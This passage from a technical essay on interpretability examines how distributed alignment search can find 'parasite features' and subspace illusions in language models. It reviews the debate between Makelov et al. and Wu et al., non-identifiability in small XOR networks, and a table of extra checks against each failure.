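Sutter and colleagues do not test graded behaviour, so the following is an inference from the two-dimensional case. The position of an activation (x₁, x₂) along the learned direction is (x₁ + x₂)/√2. If natural items differ a lot in x₁ and hardly at all in x₂, the position is nearly a linear function of x₁. It therefore correlates with any behaviour about as strongly as x₁ does, whatever causes the behaviour. If x₁ happens to correlate with the wh-licensing scores at 0.80, the position will too, to a close approximation, even though the output depends on x₂ alone at this site.

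In the island sentences, x₁ might record the kind of word before *and*, while x₂ might raise the probability of a full stop. The grading could happen at another word or in another part of the activation. Swapping the learned direction would still work on held-out phrases. The positions would follow the licensing scores to the extent that phrases with an object before *and* tend to have low scores. No published result shows that the direction in *Causal Drawbridges* works this way, but the two tests could not rule it out.

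A sweep along the direction might not help either. Suppose the log-odds of a gap after "baked cookies and won" are −2 + 2x₂, and the phrase lies at (−2, 0). Moving it along the learned direction until its position on that direction matches that of (2, 0) raises x₂ from 0 to 2, so the log-odds rise in a straight line from −2 to 2. If the natural phrases cover the same range, the curve will match them.

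Better items, such as phrases that have an object before *and* but still allow extraction, can expose such a direction when x₁ is only a stand-in for the hypothesised variable. But if x₁ is the hypothesised variable itself and only its link to the output is false, no choice of items can expose the direction.

### Gender, carrying and food

All the experiments in *Parasite Features* intervene on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They compare ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation, applies a linear map to the first two rotated coordinates, and then swaps the first of the two. In practice, the linear step adds only three adjustable numbers.

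For gender and verb number, the researchers trained maps for pythia-1b on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 held-out pairs. The flexible map had a strong effect across layers, with the strongest at layer 4, while rotations had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the ODDS at the best layer was 2.83 for the flexible map and 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, the two did about equally well, at 2.46 and 2.53.

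The paper leaves open why GPT2-medium differs. I think this model's result is the most worrying for ordinary DAS. An ODDS of 2.53 means that a difference in gender shifts the odds towards a plural verb by a factor of about 12.5. Some of that shift may come from making the singular verb less likely rather than the plural more likely, since both raise ODDS. Still, English has no rule linking gender to verb number that the rotation could have found.

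The gender rule is deliberately absurd, but a researcher might well believe that a model carries the one when it adds. Mueller and colleagues included this hypothesis in their benchmark, and Sutter and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should make the model answer 81. They trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. Rotations could not align the carry consistently, but the flexible map worked well, and best at layer 20.

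They then kept the same separating variable but changed its intended effect, so that a difference in the carry had to add or subtract a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for each number. No method of addition adds 7, for example, to the answer because the units digits produced a carry. Since the map can make the carry produce any of these effects, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model itself adds 10 for a carry.

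This works as a control only because the researchers scored each map on the false rule it was trained on. In the two-dimensional example, a control trained with swapped labels would find (1, −1)/√2 and push the verb coordinate down as effectively as the original direction pushes it up. Subtracting the control's score on the true labels would therefore make the parasite look even better.

The remaining experiment used sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment. The map learned to make Llama's answer depend on whether the noun was about food or entertainment, with food counting as negative. On held-out pairs that differed in the kind of noun, the ODDS was 3.6 at layer 22, meaning the odds shifted by a factor of about 37.

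None of the test nouns or adjectives had occurred in training. For example, the map was trained on *movie* and *dinner* and tested on *concert* and *breakfast*. A non-linear map on an untrained network failed when it was tested on new names, but a parasite feature still works on new words because the trained model distinguishes food from entertainment. The map did worse on pairs with the same kind of noun, shifting their ODDS by about 1.5 when it should not have changed them, so reporting such pairs separately can give a warning.

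### Looking at the whole plane

The flexible map swaps one coordinate of a plane, so the researchers could also examine the plane itself. For each point on it, they moved the activation of a random test sentence there and recorded how the output changed. For the gender rule, they measured the gain in log-probability of a plural verb plus the loss for a singular one. For sums, they subtracted the old answer from the new one.

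In both cases, the natural inputs formed two groups along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. Both groups lay in a region where the output did not change, so a problem without a carry kept its answer even when the researchers moved it to where problems with a carry naturally lie. The answer changed by 10 only in parts of the plane away from both groups.

For comparison, the same kind of map trained on ordinary number agreement had an ODDS of 4.3 at layer 2. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces verbs of the same number, so the direction that separates the subjects could align with the direction that steers the verb.

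Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two directions as the sign of a parasite feature. The location of the natural inputs seems to me a safer sign. The linear step stretches the plane, so directions that are perpendicular in the picture need not be perpendicular in the activation, but stretching cannot move a group of inputs from one output region into another. Parasite features also do not require perpendicular directions.

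Ordinary DAS learns a single direction, so a second is needed to define a plane. This could be the difference between the average activations of the two groups. In the two-dimensional example, this difference is (4, 0), and together with (1, 1)/√2 it spans the whole space. A sweep over both directions would show that the output does not depend on gender.

### Removing the feature

A swap tests whether changing a feature is sufficient to change the output, while ablation removes the feature to test whether the model needs it for the task. The researchers removed the plane they had found for carrying at layer 20 by projecting each activation onto the directions perpendicular to it. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13.

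If the model had needed this plane to carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. About 45% of sums of two random numbers have a carry from the units, so a model that always assumed no carry would get only about 55% right. Accuracy is slightly lower than with random planes, so the model may make some use of this plane.

A small drop does not prove that the model ignores a feature, because other components can compensate for a missing one (self-repair) and the same information may exist in several places. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the result strong evidence rather than proof. They could not run the test for the gender rule because the model cannot follow that rule.

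Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way if one removes only the learned direction. Take a masculine subject at (−2.5, 0) in the two-dimensional example. Removing its component along (1, 1)/√2 gives (−1.25, 1.25), and the output changes to *are*. The model never used this direction, but removing it still harms the output because it shifts the verb coordinate by an amount that depends on gender. Removing the whole plane gives (0, 0) and leaves the verb unchanged. So a large drop after removing a one-dimensional DAS direction does not show that the model needs it.

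### The dispute over subspace illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a narrower version of the problem. They studied the hidden activation of an MLP, which has 3,072 entries in GPT-2 small. A matrix then turns these into 768 numbers, so its null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the result, has at least 2,304 dimensions. A direction in the null space can separate inputs without affecting the output. Another direction may be able to change the output but stay dormant, with about the same value for all natural inputs. Swapping values between inputs along a mixture of the two makes the difference along the null-space direction activate the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

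Their main example used the same kind of name task as the sentence about Juana and Kristi. DAS again looked for a direction that records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. They trained one direction at the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the right name. On average, the model has no preference between the names at 100% and prefers the wrong one above 100%.

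| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its part in the null space | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, no direction is strictly disconnected from all later layers, so "null space" there means the directions that don't affect three attention heads known to copy the name. The residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect after its null-space part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation even slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name.

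The MLP direction passed a strict held-out test, in which the sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. In another experiment, replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices produced a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost every MLP between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream.

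In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They start from a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along (0, 0, 1), the coordinate that actually carries the signal, also gives 5.

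But the faithful direction also lies partly in the null space. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of only 1.8. The direction keeps 20% of its effect, so the test that exposed the MLP direction would also reject a faithful direction.

This figure depends on whether the vector left after removing the null-space part is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they swap, which gives an output of 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say that it makes the loss larger. The illusory direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and 40% without it, so neither version of the test singles it out. Because the network has only one output, removing the null-space part from each direction leaves vectors that point the same way and differ only in length. The reply's general point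 does not depend on the 20%. Natural inputs differ in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures a real difference between inputs may well overlap with the null space.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2% in a model that solves 91.6% of the cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a reduction of about 50% in log-odds, although the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components contribute to the task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. A direction that passes only on log-odds gives less reason for concern than one that also changes the model's answer, but the 46.7% still needs an explanation,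 because the whole swap gives −8%.

A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues made GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used DAS to learn a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated each direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only needs to return the source's answer and probably would not work for any other fact. This criticism is right, and a held-out test would address it, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

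The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues had shown that DAS can find a faithful direction. They had also conceded that rotating the hidden layer of their small network makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They thought it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

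*Parasite Features* accepts part of each argument. It agrees with Wu and colleagues that using the null space does not in itself make a direction unfaithful. According to the paper, a direction is unfaithful when it joins two directions that the model does not connect. The separating direction need not be in the null space, since the model may later use a subject's gender to choose between *he* and *she*. The steering direction need not be dormant, since the model uses it to choose verbs for other subjects. The earlier illusions, which join a null-space direction to a dormant one, are therefore a special case.

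The broader definition weakens two pieces of earlier advice. Removing the null-space part can't expose a parasite feature that has none. Every parasite feature in the new paper was found in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommended searching because they thought illusions were less likely there. A parasite feature also doesn't always produce a divergent representation, because the altered activation may resemble one the model computes for another sentence.

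### Several explanations for one network

Even without a parasite feature, a successful explanation may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses the term non-identifiability for cases where several incompatible explanations meet the accepted criteria. The paper studies networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

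The researchers searched this network in two ways. In the first search, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that made no errors. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in these circuits, in every way consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In the second search, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 arrangements with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula.

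Some of the variety is superficial. For another XOR network, the paper lists all the formulas that fit. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and another combines "both" with "neither". Both formulas use the same neurons with true and false swapped, so they are hardly rival explanations. But even for a single formula, either of two neurons can hold "A or B", which gives two different claims about where the network stores it.

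Testing on unseen inputs could not show which arrangement is correct, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the IIA in this study already covers all sixteen pairs of base and source. An input such as 0.5 would be new to the network, but the formulas make no prediction for it. This IIA changes one variable at a time. A stricter test could use the same inputs but swap two variables at once, from different sources, which might rule out some arrangements.

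The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuits with their interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of arrangements of a formula rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one arrangement. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. Adding noise to the training inputs did not significantly change the number of arrangements.

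A language model has an endless supply of unseen inputs, so held-out tests can eliminate many explanations that would survive in a network with only four inputs. They can't eliminate a false explanation that makes the same predictions as the true one for all the inputs in question, and the theorem about parasite features shows that such explanations can exist. Parasite features are a different problem from multiple alignments, since a parasite feature can be the only alignment a search finds, and several alignments can exist without any of them being parasitic.

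*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers whether it matters if an explanation is unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so may be good enough. Parasite features show a limit to this answer, because they can allow control without prediction. An engineer could use the gender direction to turn *is* into *are*, but anyone trying to predict the verb from positions along it would learn only whether the subject was a man or a woman.

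### Matching checks to failures

| Extra check | What it can catch | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation at the same site | A direction that works only in a mixture of base and source, such as the MLP direction in GPT-2 | Two real signals may cancel out, and for sums the swap transfers the whole answer, not only the carry |
| Train the same map on false rules and score it on those rules | A map flexible enough to attach a variable to almost any effect | A false rule may fail only because the model has no direction that steers towards its output |
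| Move activations around the whole plane | Inputs that differ along one direction while the output depends on another | The relevant space may have more than two dimensions |
| Remove the plane and compare with random planes | A route that the model does not need | Self-repair and duplicate information can hide a real role |
| Remove the null-space part | Illusions in an MLP | Faithful directions may fail, and parasite features may pass |
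| Add items that separate a suspected cue from the behaviour | A stand-in such as the object before *and* | The variable may be right while its link to the output is false |
| Test rival hypotheses and sites, and swap several variables together | An explanation that is only one of many | The search covers only the rivals someone thought of |

Swapping the whole activation takes the least compute of these checks because it requires no training. In the island study, it would be most useful at the word *and* in layer 6 of gpt2, where the learned direction had a strong effect on held-out phrases. If the whole swap had hardly any effect, the direction would probably be a parasite feature. If the swap had an effect similar to the direction's, the site would at least carry information that the model uses, and a sweep over the plane could then test whether the learned direction contains that information.
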